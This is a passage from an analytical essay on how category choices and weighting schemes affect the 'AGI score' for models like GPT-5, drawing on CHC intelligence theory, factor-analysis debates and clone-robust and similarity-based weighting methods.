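This was partly a return to an older division. Carroll's eight abilities, as *Giftedness* lists them, already included memory and learning as one ability and retrieval as another. But Carroll didn't have a separate broad ability for short-term memory. The boundaries have moved like this:

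| List | Holding information briefly | Learning new material | Retrieving known material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll, 1993 | Memory and learning | Memory and learning | Retrieval |
| McGrew, 2009 | Short-term memory | Long-term storage and retrieval | Long-term storage and retrieval |
| Schneider and McGrew, 2018 | Working memory | Learning efficiency | Retrieval fluency |

In these lists, Carroll and McGrew each had two memory abilities, but they divided memory in different places. The 2018 revision uses both divisions, so it has three.

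LaForte, Dailey and McGrew (2025), in *WJ V Technical Abstract*, cite 15 to 20 years of factor-analytic research to justify the newest division, which separates storage from retrieval. The fifth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson, a large battery of cognitive and school tests, now scores the two abilities separately. Wu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson V Assessments*, analysed results from 5,174 people who took the battery. Two tests of remembering stories and one of spoken language had loadings of about 0.7 on a storage factor, and two tests of quickly producing words had loadings between 0.74 and 0.80 on a retrieval factor.

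McGrew's 2023 paper has another kind of evidence that learning and retrieval are separate abilities. Its network analysis of 670 teenagers' results measured how strongly each pair of abilities is related after removing what the pair shares with all the others. Retrieval had a link of 0.39 with processing speed, while learning had notable links with reasoning and visual processing. If learning and retrieval were one ability, their links to the other abilities should have been similar.

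So the division is reasonable, but the abilities it separates are less well defined than their names suggest. In McGrew's factor analysis of 46 tests from an earlier edition of the Woodcock–Johnson, the main indicators of learning were a test of memory for names and a test of learning to read symbols as words. Neither is among the three tests that define the storage factor in the fifth edition, and LaForte and colleagues now list the symbol-learning test under visual processing and reasoning. The two studies use largely different evidence for an ability called learning.

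The AGI score's retrieval category also includes more than the ability described in this research. Four of the category's ten points are for avoiding hallucinations, which is about accuracy, while the human ability is mainly about the speed and ease of retrieval.

### Rules for choosing a number

In factor analysis, a researcher has to decide how many factors to keep. Most methods start from eigenvalues. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in test results the factor accounts for, in units of one test's variation. A factor with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variation as three tests contribute.

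The simplest rule, Kaiser's criterion, is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a factor that accounts for less variance than a single test doesn't seem worth having. Morton and Altschul say that nobody should ever use it. One problem is that random data also produce eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis therefore generates random data with the same number of tests and people, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding random ones. This makes the cutoff higher in small samples. With 28 unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue averages about 1.8 if 200 people take them and about 1.3 if 1,000 do.

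Another method is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and look for the bend where the curve flattens out. The British Psychological Society's *Finding the magic number* describes this as useful but subjective, and recommends combining it with a more robust method. One option is the minimum average partial (MAP) method, where the researcher removes factors one at a time and stops when the average squared correlation among what remains is at its lowest. There are many other methods, and Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone (2013) compare ten in *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors*.

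An imaginary battery shows how misleading such rules can be. Suppose there really are seven broad abilities, and that each has k tests. Any two tests of the same ability have a correlation of 0.6, and any two tests of different abilities have a correlation of 0.4. A researcher who knew the correlations exactly would find one very large eigenvalue, reflecting what all the tests share, and six smaller ones that separate the seven abilities from each other. Each of the six would be

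eigenvalue = 1 + (k − 1) × 0.6 − k × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.2k

With two tests per ability, this is 0.8, and Kaiser's criterion gives one factor. With four, it's 1.2, and the criterion gives seven, although the abilities and the correlations haven't changed. Parallel analysis would also give one factor with two tests per ability, and in a small sample it could easily miss some of the seven even with four.

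This is close to how real batteries look. The core cognitive part of the latest Woodcock–Johnson has 14 tests, arranged in seven pairs.

The methods considered so far are exploratory, because the researcher doesn't say in advance which tests belong together. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first specifies a model, including the number of factors and the tests that load on each, then checks how closely it reproduces the observed correlations. This makes better use of existing theory. But it only compares models that someone thought to specify, and a model with more factors can fit the data more easily.

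The two approaches can give different results for the same children. The fifth edition of the Wechsler children's test has five categories because its publisher split perceptual reasoning in two. In *The Internal Structure of the WISC-V in Chile*, Rodríguez-Cancino and Concha-Salgado (2024) analysed 15 subtests taken by 853 children and adolescents. Their exploratory analysis favoured four factors, while their confirmatory analysis supported both four and five. They concluded that each version has advantages and disadvantages. The publisher had used only confirmatory analysis, and *Structural validity of the German WISC-V beyond primary assessment* gives this as one reason independent researchers have questioned the fifth category.

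### What is the right number for?

Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argue in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that the methods disagree partly because researchers have different goals. Some want the model closest to the real structure of the population, while others want the one that will best predict the results of a new sample. In samples of ordinary size, these may be different models, although people often assume they are the same.

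The reason is that a model can be wrong in two ways:

total error ≈ approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error arises because the model is too simple for reality, and adding factors reduces it. Estimation error arises because the researcher has only a sample of people, and adding factors increases it, since the researcher must estimate more loadings from the same data. With few people, a model with four factors may predict new results better than one with seven, even if the model with seven is closer to the truth. As the sample grows, estimation error shrinks and the larger model can predict better. Two careful researchers could recommend different numbers of factors for the same battery just because one tested 300 people and the other 5,000.

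Preacher and colleagues also doubt that there is a true number of factors. Real relationships between tests and abilities are rarely exactly linear, and loadings probably differ somewhat from person to person, so every factor model is an approximation. Cattell thought researchers should ask how many factors are worth keeping. On this view, some numbers of broad abilities are clearly worse than others, but the best number depends on the purpose.

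I don't think this makes the count meaningless, and neither do they.

 They consider the search worthwhile as long as researchers first say what they mean by the right number.

### An ability needs tests before it can appear

A factor explains correlations between tests, so an ability can't show up as a factor unless the battery has at least two tests of it, and preferably more. The choice of tests therefore partly determines which factors psychologists find.

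McGrew compared two analyses of Woodcock–Johnson tests. In the first, Carroll analysed 29 tests from an older edition and found a weak factor, which depended mostly on one test of writing speed. He tentatively called it "language" and thought it needed more research. The later analysis of 46 tests included more reading, spelling and writing tests, and a clear reading and writing factor appeared. McGrew thinks the two factors are probably the same ability, and that the older set had too few tests of it.

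Retrieval, by contrast, did not appear as a factor. Only two of the 46 tests measured it, retrieval fluency and rapid picture naming, and both loaded on speed factors instead. The newest edition has more retrieval tests, and a retrieval factor now appears.

The way a model treats *g* can also change the number of broad abilities. With the same 46 tests, McGrew found two speed factors, one for simple cognitive tasks and one for schoolwork, when he let each test load directly on *g*. In a model where *g* influenced the tests only through the broad abilities, the two speed factors were negatively correlated, which made little sense. He therefore merged them, reducing the number of broad factors from ten to nine.

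CHC may be missing some important abilities because it grew out of intelligence testing. *How do we measure attention?* points out that CHC has no broad ability for attention, which appears instead as an aspect of reasoning, working memory and speed. Google DeepMind's framework, which draws on other parts of cognitive science, makes attention one of its ten faculties. Attention could be a separate ability or a property of many different systems, and a battery with few attention tests can't show which.

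### Have psychologists counted too many?

Thomas Frazier and Eric Youngstrom argued in 2007 that publishers of intelligence tests were claiming too many factors. They examined tests from different periods and compared the number of factors publishers claimed with the number that parallel analysis and MAP supported. Newer tests claimed more factors (the correlation with time was 0.56) and exceeded the supported number by a wider margin. The likely causes they listed included more complex theories, lenient statistical criteria and publishers' wish to give clinicians more scores to interpret. They recommended either longer tests that could measure the extra factors properly or short tests that measure only general ability.

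Stefan Dombrowski, Ryan McGill and Gary Canivez later reached a similar conclusion about the fourth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson. Its cognitive battery was supposed to measure seven broad abilities, but their exploratory analyses of the publisher's data on school-age children supported only four.

The criticism extends to the research behind CHC. Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, reanalysed a selection of Carroll's datasets with confirmatory factor analysis, whereas his survey had used exploratory methods. They found that he had probably extracted too many broad abilities from most of them. They also calculated how much of the variation in a score reflects the broad ability itself once *g* is removed. For almost all the broad abilities, little or nothing worth interpreting remained. More remained for speed and visual processing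 in one set of results, after most of the figures in a table were corrected.

These are two different complaints. If Carroll extracted too many factors, some of his abilities may not exist as separate dimensions. If a broad ability adds little beyond *g*, it may still be real, but a psychologist learns little from scoring it separately because most people's broad abilities are at similar levels. That is a good reason not to read much into small differences in a child's profile. GPT-5's abilities are at very different levels, with scores of 100% in mathematics and 0% in memory storage, so the same argument is a poor reason to merge its categories.

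In 2019, Canivez and Youngstrom made a broader case against CHC, arguing that Horn's and Carroll's theories conflict too deeply, especially over *g*, to be combined. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to that article for the framework's limitations, but they also call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. A model can have more support than its rivals without settling how many broad abilities there are.

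### The replies

As the imaginary battery with seven abilities illustrates, a strong general factor can hide real broad abilities from the usual retention rules, especially if each ability has only two or three tests. Frazier and Youngstrom treated parallel analysis and MAP as the gold standard, but if those methods undercount in batteries like these, some of the apparent excess of factors comes from the methods. McGill (2017), in *Are Contemporary Intelligence Tests Overfactored?*, compared statistical criteria with publishers' claims for several popular tests and concluded that the earlier concern may have been overstated. That conclusion carries some weight because McGill is also one of the critics who reanalysed Carroll's data and the Woodcock–Johnson.

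As part of his 2023 defence, McGrew objects to researchers who apply the same narrow set of techniques to every new test, follow rigid statistical rules and pay little attention to theory. He cites Carroll, who said that factor analysis in some ways "depends more on art than science". This is a fair answer to anyone who treats parallel analysis as conclusive. But in giving it, McGrew concedes that the number of broad abilities depends partly on the judgment of experts, who disagree.

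McGrew takes the charge that the evidence is circular more seriously. The developers of the Woodcock–Johnson tests used CHC to design them, then used people's results on those tests to support CHC. He accepts that this was a reasonable criticism early on but considers it moot now, because other researchers have found the same structure elsewhere. In one study of more than 3,900 people and six different batteries, the CHC classification held for all but one of 66 tests. This is strong evidence that CHC groups the tests sensibly, but it is not fully independent, because by McGrew's own account CHC has guided the design of most major intelligence tests.

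The fifth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson answers another criticism, that publishers rely too much on confirmatory analysis. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the authors divided the sample into six age groups and split each group at random into two halves. They used four exploratory methods on one half, including network analysis, and combined the results with existing theory to build a model. Then they tested the finished model on the other half without changing it. The result has ten broad factors:

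- knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge
- fluid reasoning and working memory
- long-term storage and retrieval fluency
- visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed.

This is almost the same list as the AGI score's ten categories, which is unsurprising because McGrew worked on both. Wu and colleagues then used 57 tests to check whether the ten factors fit equally well across sexes, ethnic groups and ages, and found that they did. The typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts was about 0.05. With an average of nearly six tests per factor, this is better evidence than a short battery could provide.

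The study still doesn't show that ten is the right number. It compared three kinds of final model, all with the same ten broad factors, which differed only in whether they included *g* above the factors and narrow abilities below. A good fit shows that ten factors can describe the results well, but nine or eleven might too. An independent reanalysis would be useful, because two of the study's four authors work for the publisher, and McGrew and LaForte co-wrote the test.

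The comparison didn't settle the dispute over *g* either, because all three models fit about equally well. The paper favors the version without *g* as more parsimonious. That version has one fewer ability, but it needs 45 correlations to connect the ten factors, while a model with *g* needs only ten loadings.

### Fluid reasoning and *g*

The number of broad abilities also depends on whether fluid reasoning is one of them. The Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson found that once he removed measurement error, fluid reasoning and *g* were nearly or exactly the same dimension. If he is right, the stratum II ability called fluid reasoning is really *g*, the general factor at stratum III.

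The idea is plausible, since solving unfamiliar problems is close to what many people mean by general intelligence. McGrew's network analysis gives it some indirect support. Fluid reasoning was the most central of the eight cognitive abilities in both the network that included reading and the one that included mathematics. Working memory came second on most measures.

But McGrew's factor analysis of the 46 tests didn't support Gustafsson. If fluid reasoning were identical to *g*, its loading on *g* would be close to 1. It was 0.83, which means that *g* accounted for about 69% of the variation in fluid reasoning. Knowledge (0.89), reading and writing, quantitative knowledge and working memory all had higher loadings.

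The choice of tests probably matters here too. Many of the 46 tests covered reading, writing or mathematics, which would make *g* closer to school learning. It would be closer to reasoning if most of the tests were puzzles.

Carroll thought that his own analyses were evidence against Gustafsson's view, but he didn't reject it completely, because he found fluid reasoning hard to measure separately from *g*. The 46 tests show the same difficulty. Once *g* was accounted for, the fluid reasoning factor had one strong indicator, a test of working out rules, with a loading of 0.54. The next strongest was a test of following spoken instructions (0.40), which McGrew hadn't expected to load on this factor and which also depends heavily on working memory. A test of logical deduction had a loading of only 0.18, and two tests of reasoning with numbers loaded on quantitative knowledge instead.

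Any choice of weights for an AGI score favors some theories of how abilities are organized over others. With ten equal categories, reasoning counts for 10% of the score, the same as hearing. That fits Carroll's and Horn's theories, in which reasoning is one broad ability among several. But if Gustafsson is right that reasoning is the general ability itself, it seems odd to give it the same weight as one of the abilities beneath it.

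### Why there are no weights in this research

None of these theories covers how much each broad ability should count. A test's loading on a factor depends on how much the people in the sample differ, and does not measure how important the ability is. If everyone could recognise faces equally well, factor analysis would not find that ability, no matter how much people needed it.

Test publishers have to choose weights when they calculate a general score, but they have less reason to worry about the choice. The fourth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson gave its tests different weights at different ages. LaForte and colleagues report that the weighted scores correlated almost perfectly with equally weighted ones, so the fifth edition counts eight tests equally.

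Two of those eight now cover long-term memory, one for storage and one for retrieval. This split gives long-term memory a quarter of the general score, while vision has an eighth. Hearing is no longer one of the eight. The publisher moved the hearing tests to a supplementary collection, partly because researchers know less about auditory abilities and partly because users had complained that poor hearing scores lowered some people's general scores. In the October 2025 AGI score, hearing still counts for 10%.

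## Can weights be set so that splitting a category changes nothing?

An evaluator can stop a split from changing the total by making the new parts share the old category's weight. If memory storage is worth 10% and someone divides it into three parts, those parts together are still worth 10%. More elaborate methods measure how similar categories are and give similar ones less weight. These methods mostly work as intended, but the evaluator still has to choose a starting list of categories or a way of measuring similarity.

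### Sharing out a parent's weight

The October 2025 AGI score divides the points for each of its ten categories among narrower abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give four of memory storage's ten points to associative memory, which covers linking a face to a name, following a user's preferences and carrying out a procedure learned earlier. Scoring these three tasks separately and dividing the four points among them would leave GPT-5's total at 57%.

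This only protects the score against splits that come after someone has fixed the starting list. The same ten abilities get different weights depending on where the sharing begins:

| Starting list | Weight of each long-term memory category | Weight of speed | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten published categories | 10% | 10% | 57.0% |
| Nine categories, with long-term memory as one | 5.6% | 11.1% | 61.1% |
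| The project page's four headings | 6.3% | 25% | 53.5% |

All three rows follow the rule, so we can't use it to choose among them. The rule also doesn't determine where a new ability belongs. A test of emotional intelligence would count for 9.1% of the total score as an eleventh category, but as a sixth part of reasoning it would share reasoning's 10% with deduction, induction and the other parts.

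A stricter version assigns weights to the tasks themselves. The total is then the sum of each task's weight times its result, so the categories don't affect it. When every category counted equally, putting picture puzzles and visual working memory in the vision category raised GPT-5's score from 57% to 58.9%. If those tasks kept their own weights, the total would stay at 57% whichever category they were in.

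If each task has a fixed weight, regrouping tasks doesn't change the score, but somebody still has to set the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give speech recognition four points and planning one, and people could argue about those numbers instead of the categories. Giving every task the same weight wouldn't settle it either, because tasks can be split too. Speech recognition could be one task or separate tasks for strong accents, background noise and several people talking at once. Giving each of these the weight of a full task would triple the weight of speech recognition relative to other tasks, so splitting could again change the score.

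### Weights that depend on similarity

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure the diversity of a plant or animal community. Most of their indices treat any two species as having nothing in common, so six species of barnacle score as high as six very different animals. Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* (2012) calls this assumption the naive model and proposes measures that avoid it. The user rates the similarity of each pair of species from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). A species is "ordinary" if an individual picked at random from the community is likely to be similar to it, and a community is diverse if its members are, on average, not very ordinary.

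*Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) works out which mix of species gives the greatest diversity. One example is a pond with one newt species and two similar frog species. Equal shares would make the pond two-thirds frog. If the frogs were identical, the best mix would be half newt and a quarter of each frog. With the similarities in the example, the best mix is 47.8% newt and 26.1% of each frog.

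The same calculation can produce weights for an AGI score. We look for weights that satisfy this equation for every category i:

weight of i + Σ (similarity of i and j × weight of j) = 1

The sum covers all the other categories j. If none of the weights is negative, we scale them to add up to 100%.

Suppose memory storage and retrieval have a similarity of s, and every other pair of categories has a similarity of 0. The two memory categories then each get a weight of 1/(1 + s), and the other eight get 1. GPT-5's marks in those eight add up to 530, so

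GPT-5's total = (530 + 40/(1 + s)) / (8 + 2/(1 + s))

| Similarity of storage and retrieval | Share of each memory category | Share of each other category | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 10.7% | 59.6% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 61.1% |

The first row shows the published score, and the last shows the score with the two categories merged. People who disagree about whether long-term memory is one ability or two may still agree that the similarity is between 0.3 and 0.7, which would put GPT-5's score between 58.8% and 60.3%.

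Similarity also limits what anyone can gain by splitting a category many times. If a category has m parts, and each pair of parts has a similarity of s, the parts have a combined weight of

m / (1 + (m − 1)s)

The combined weight of m categories with similarity s between each pair is never more than 1/s times the weight of a single unrelated category, however large m is. Making each of the three kinds of memory storage a full category lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 47.5% when all categories count equally. If the weights accounted for a similarity of 0.5 between the three, the score would fall only to 54.3%, and with a similarity of 0.8, to 56.1%. Even with a hundred kinds of memory storage at a similarity of 0.8, it would not fall below 55.6%.

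Splitting a category changes nothing only when the parts are identical. If they differ, their combined weight rises somewhat. This seems reasonable, since two tests of different things provide more information than two tests of the same thing.

Leinster and Cobbold also point out that their approach can work without an agreed list of species. Biologists often can't say where one species of microbe ends and another begins, but they can measure how similar two samples are. Likewise, an evaluator could skip categories and calculate weights from the similarities between individual tests.

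But suppose working memory has a similarity of 0.7 to both reasoning and memory storage, which have a similarity of only 0.3 to each other. The equation then gives working memory a negative weight. The most diverse mix gives it no weight, so a system could lose its working memory completely and keep the same score.

Leinster and Meckes defend this kind of result with the example of a forest that has one species of oak and ten of pine. Adding an eleventh pine species makes the forest even more dominated by pine, so removing it should count as a gain in diversity. Anyone who values the difference between two kinds of pine should give them a lower similarity. Leinster and Meckes prove that every item keeps some weight if each item's similarities to the others add up to less than 1, or if the similarities come from a family tree. In one of their examples, two species have a similarity of 0.8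 if they belong to the same genus, 0.5 if they share only a family, and 0 otherwise.

CHC theory also arranges abilities in a tree, so an evaluator could derive similarities from it, but the score would then depend on the tree's levels again. If categories under the same heading on the project page had a similarity of 0.5, and all other pairs had 0, GPT-5 would score 55.5%. Speed would get 18% of the weight only because it has no other category under its heading.

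### Clone-robust weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, address the problem for AI benchmarks directly. They represent each task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and set out what a good weighting rule should do:

- Every task gets some weight, which rules out leaving working memory with none.
- If the distances between tasks give no reason to treat two of them differently, they get the same weight.
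- Near-copies, or "clones", get nearly the same weight as each other.
- A small change in the tasks causes only a small change in the weights.
- Adding a clone of a task changes the weights only of tasks near it.

A more obvious fifth requirement would be that a task and its clones together weigh as much as the task did alone. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with the third requirement if the second holds. Suppose a score consists of one hearing test and three very similar memory tests, A, B and C. Hearing should get half the weight and the memory tests the other half. If B and C are much closer to each other than to A, they count together as one clone of A, so A gets a quarter and B and C get an eighth each. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth.

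In both cases, the three memory tests can be as similar as we like, so A's weight would depend on differences too small to matter. In the first case, A would have twice the weight of tests that are almost the same as it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the obvious requirement and keep the weaker one. Under their rule, splitting memory storage into near-copies would hardly affect the weight of hearing, but it could reduce the weight of working memory if working memory is similar enough to memory storage.

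Rules with all five properties provably exist for Euclidean space with any number of dimensions. One such rule places a ball of the same radius around each task. Volume inside only one ball counts entirely toward that ball's task, while volume where balls overlap is divided equally among their tasks. A task's weight is its share of the total volume covered by the balls, so a task whose ball overlaps others gets less weight than one whose ball doesn't.

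We can try this on GPT-5 by placing the categories on a line, with memory storage and retrieval one unit apart and the other categories too far away to overlap with anything. With a radius of 1, each ball is a stretch of line two units long, and the two memory balls overlap by one unit. Each memory category gets the unit that doesn't overlap plus half of the unit that does, so it has three-quarters of the weight of any other category. GPT-5 then scores 58.9%. If the radius is 0.5, the two balls only touch and GPT-5 scores 57%. If it is 2, they overlap more and GPT-5 scores 60%.

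Somebody therefore has to choose the radius. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that averaging over many radii also works, but then somebody has to choose the range. They also assume that the benchmark's designer supplies the distances between tasks. They say that choosing a distance measure is beyond the scope of their work and refer designers to existing research on measuring how similar datasets are.

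Their paper also mentions a simpler approach of sorting tasks into clusters, giving each cluster the same weight, and dividing that weight among its members. This is much like what the October 2025 score does, but it can make weights change abruptly. If an evaluator merged any two categories with a similarity above 0.5, a change in similarity from 0.49 to 0.51 would move GPT-5's score from 57% to 61.1%. With the 1/(1 + s) weights, the same change would move the score by less than a tenth of a point.

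### Clones in elections

The word "clone" comes from research on voting. When people vote for one candidate each, two similar candidates may split 60% of the vote and both lose to a rival with 40%. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) generalised the idea that a voting rule should avoid this. A group of candidates are clones if every voter ranks them with no other candidate in between. Under a rule that is independent of clones, adding another clone can't change whether a member of the group wins.

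This protects against near-duplicate AI models, not against split categories. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as an election in which the AI models are the candidates and the tasks are the voters, so Tideman's clones would be two nearly identical models. A plain average already handles those, because GPT-5's 57% doesn't change if OpenAI releases another model much like it.

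If categories are treated as voters, splitting a category adds a voter who agrees with an existing one. An election should count both voters because they are different people. There is no such reason to count a memory test twice, so a rule that is fair to voters can be bad for categories.

### Weights from a game

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method called Nash averaging that handles duplicate tasks. Two imaginary players compete. One chooses a mix of AI systems to get a high score, while the other chooses a mix of tasks to keep the score low. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix, and the second player's mix gives the task weights. If there are several equilibria, the method picks the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

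Adding an exact copy of a task gives the second player no new option, so the original and the copy share the original's weight. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with three systems that beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each has a weight of one-third. If we add a copy of the third system, the first two keep their thirds, and the third system and its copy get a sixth each. A plain average would instead rate the second system best, because it now beats two opponents.

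Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 entries, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place with the best AI systems. The researchers suggest that AI had appeared better than people at these games because the collection contained too many games that suited AI.

Nash averaging would be a poor way to calculate an AGI score. Applied to the published category marks of GPT-4 and GPT-5, it puts all the weight on memory storage, where both models have zero, so both get a total of 0%. Splitting storage into three would leave both totals at 0%, as intended, but the score wouldn't reflect anything else the models can do. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly objects that the method may judge systems on just a few tasks even when there are plenty of data. It adds that a method designed to ignore duplicate tasks leaves the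 evaluator no way to give important tasks more weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user. They also note that the weights depend on which systems take part, and can jump after a tiny change in the results. In one of their examples, two systems have half the weight each, and the slightest further change gives all the weight to one.

The guarantees of Nash averaging and independence of clones also apply only to exact clones. For Nash averaging, a copied task must give every system the same result as the original. For independence of clones, cloned candidates must be next to each other in every voter's ranking. Berriaud and Wattenhofer call such guarantees brittle because they fail if a copy differs slightly from the original. GPT-5 scored 0% in one long-term memory category and 40% in the other, so the two aren't exact copies, though they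 may be closely related in people.

### Counting independent signals

Evaluators can also check how much redundancy a set of tests contains before deciding what to do about it. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, did this for 22 AI benchmarks. They break down the differences between models' results into independent dimensions, much as factor analysis does, and work out the share of the variation that each dimension accounts for. From these shares, they calculate

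effective dimensionality = 1 / (share₁² + share₂² + …)

The result is 1 if one dimension accounts for everything, and 6 if six dimensions account for a sixth each. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species when they ignore similarity between species.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao found that the six benchmarks had an effective dimensionality of only 1.7. Two of them, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects), had a correlation of 0.96, so they ranked the models in nearly the same order.

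Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, which suggests that it added almost no information. But including it had raised the weight of whatever it has in common with the benchmark it overlaps with from a fifth of the average to a third. Removing it dropped the leading model to fourth place and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places, although the ranking as a whole remained similar and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

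Sha and Zhao also tried 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. That share was 12% when the weights stayed fairly close to equal and 63% when they varied widely. The original leader had come first overall despite ranking only 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark.

Category names turned out to be a poor guide to redundancy. One benchmark of how well models use software functions lists 20 categories, which Sha and Zhao sorted into seven groups by their correlations. The largest group contains six categories, so it makes up 30% of an average over the 20 categories but 14% of an average over the seven groups. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects range from physics to the humanities, yet their average correlation was 0.95. BigCodeBench has only one label, practical coding, but had the highest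 effective dimensionality of all, at about 29. Sha and Zhao warn that their measure tends to overestimate, and only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions could be distinguished from chance.

However, a low effective dimensionality doesn't prove that categories are clones. Ten categories that all correlate at 0.4 with each other, which is typical for people, would have an effective dimensionality of 4.1, even though each measures something the others don't. An evaluator can treat a low value as a sign of possible double counting, but correlation alone can't establish double counting, and the value of 4.1 doesn't identify six categories to remove.

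### Similar in people, or similar in AI?

Similarity-based weights replace a yes-or-no decision about merging with a number that people can try to measure. This is an improvement, especially when the evidence shows that two abilities are related but distinct. But Leinster and Cobbold let the user choose the kind of similarity. For example, genetic similarities produce a measure of genetic diversity, while similarities in what organisms do produce a measure of functional diversity. For an AGI score, similarity could mean that two tests have similar content, that the same people do well on both, or that the same AI models do.

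Similarities measured in people and in AI models can disagree, and the choice between them can affect the score as much as any regrouping. If every pair of the ten categories has a similarity of 0.4, as correlations in people might suggest, all ten get equal weights and GPT-5 keeps its 57%. Suppose AI models instead show a similarity of 0.95 for each pair among knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 0.4 for every other pair. The weight of each of those three would fall from 10% to 4.4%, and GPT-5 would score 47.4%, close to its score if we merge the three. The 0.95 comes from the exam subjects in MMLU-Pro, so it is only a guess about these three categories.

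Equal weights can therefore reflect quite different beliefs about the categories. Berriaud and Wattenhofer note that equal weights could mean the tasks are all very different, all alike, or just arranged symmetrically.

Correlations between AI models also depend on which models are in the sample. Sha and Zhao found that MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 well-known models, but about +0.5 among all 4,576. Much of the difference arose because the two groups had different mixes of small and large models. If we used these correlations as similarities and counted negative ones as 0, each benchmark would have full weight in the smaller sample and two-thirds weight in the larger one. Even benchmarks that appear to test the same ability can rank models differently, according to research that Gordienko and colleagues cite.

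Correlations also ignore how far one ability lags behind another. If knowledge and memory improved together in every new model, weights based on correlation would treat the two as duplicates and reduce the weight of memory, even if every model's memory were still very poor.

Evaluators can't yet calculate a correlation for memory storage, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. They can calculate one once some models can store new memories and others can't. If they then base the weights on it, GPT-5's total will change because other companies have released better models, even though GPT-5 and the tests haven't changed.

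## Is there a right level of detail for defining general intelligence?

An evaluator can prevent splitting an ability from changing the total score, but only after choosing a starting list of abilities or a measure of similarity. That choice would be unnecessary if one list were correct. A list might be correct because it matches how the mind is divided, because it is neutral, because it suits the purpose of the score, or because experts recommend it. Each of these criteria rules out some bad lists, but none identifies a single correct list.

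### Do broad abilities mark real divisions of the mind?

Factor analysis hasn't settled the number of broad abilities, but the effects of brain injuries are evidence that some abilities are separate, because an injury can destroy one ability and leave others almost intact. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison could still reason, hold a conversation and keep a number in mind, but he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Other patients can repeat only one or two digits immediately after hearing them, yet their long-term learning is normal.

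Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is good evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly different mechanisms, because neither can just be an easier version of the other. It therefore supports the AGI score's separation of working memory from memory storage. Molaison could still recall his childhood, which supports separating storage from retrieval.

However, brain damage can also separate abilities that the score groups together. Over several days of practice, Molaison got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. Some people lose the ability to read after a stroke but can still write. Others can't recognise faces but have little trouble with other objects. If every ability that can be lost separately had its own category, there would be many more than ten categories.

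Evidence from human development is mixed on how finely to divide abilities. Some children with early damage to the hippocampus can barely remember what happened that day, but still learn to read and pick up a fairly normal amount of general knowledge. This suggests splitting memory storage further, into memory for events and memory for facts. Ageing supports a shorter list of abilities. Reasoning, speed and the learning of new material tend to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing into middle age or later. This is a good reason to separate fluid from crystallized ability, but a weaker reason to separate reasoning, speed and learning from each other, since they decline roughly together.

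Abilities have real divisions at several levels, and stratum II is only one of those levels. Even if there were exactly ten broad abilities, that wouldn't mean each should count for 10% of the score. The heart and the gallbladder are both real organs, but giving them equal weight would be a poor way to measure a patient's health.

AI may also lack divisions that exist in the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. For language models, there is a separate reason to distinguish storage from working memory. A model keeps what it learned in training in parameters that normally stay fixed during use, and handles new information in its context. By that reasoning, though, we should merge its knowledge, literacy and mathematics, because they are all stored in the same parameters.

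Engineers may eventually provide better evidence about which abilities are separable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting a model's parameters in response to experience. If adding such a module improved only storage, it would show that storage is a separable part of that AI, much as Molaison's operation showed for people.

A harsher complaint is that a theory of human minds is being used to justify gerrymandered borders around intelligence. An AI that saves notes to an external file and reads them the next day gets no credit for memory storage under this score, because such tools count as workarounds. Yet GPT-5 could reason at length in writing before answering, which arguably also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness elsewhere. A future AGI might consist of several parts that are each stupid alone, and it isn't obvious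 which of them an evaluator should be allowed to switch off.

This is a fair question about the boundaries of an AI system, but it is a weaker objection to the ten categories. Most of them come from lists that psychologists drew up before GPT-5 existed, and there is no sign that anyone chose them to produce a particular score.

### Are equal weights neutral?

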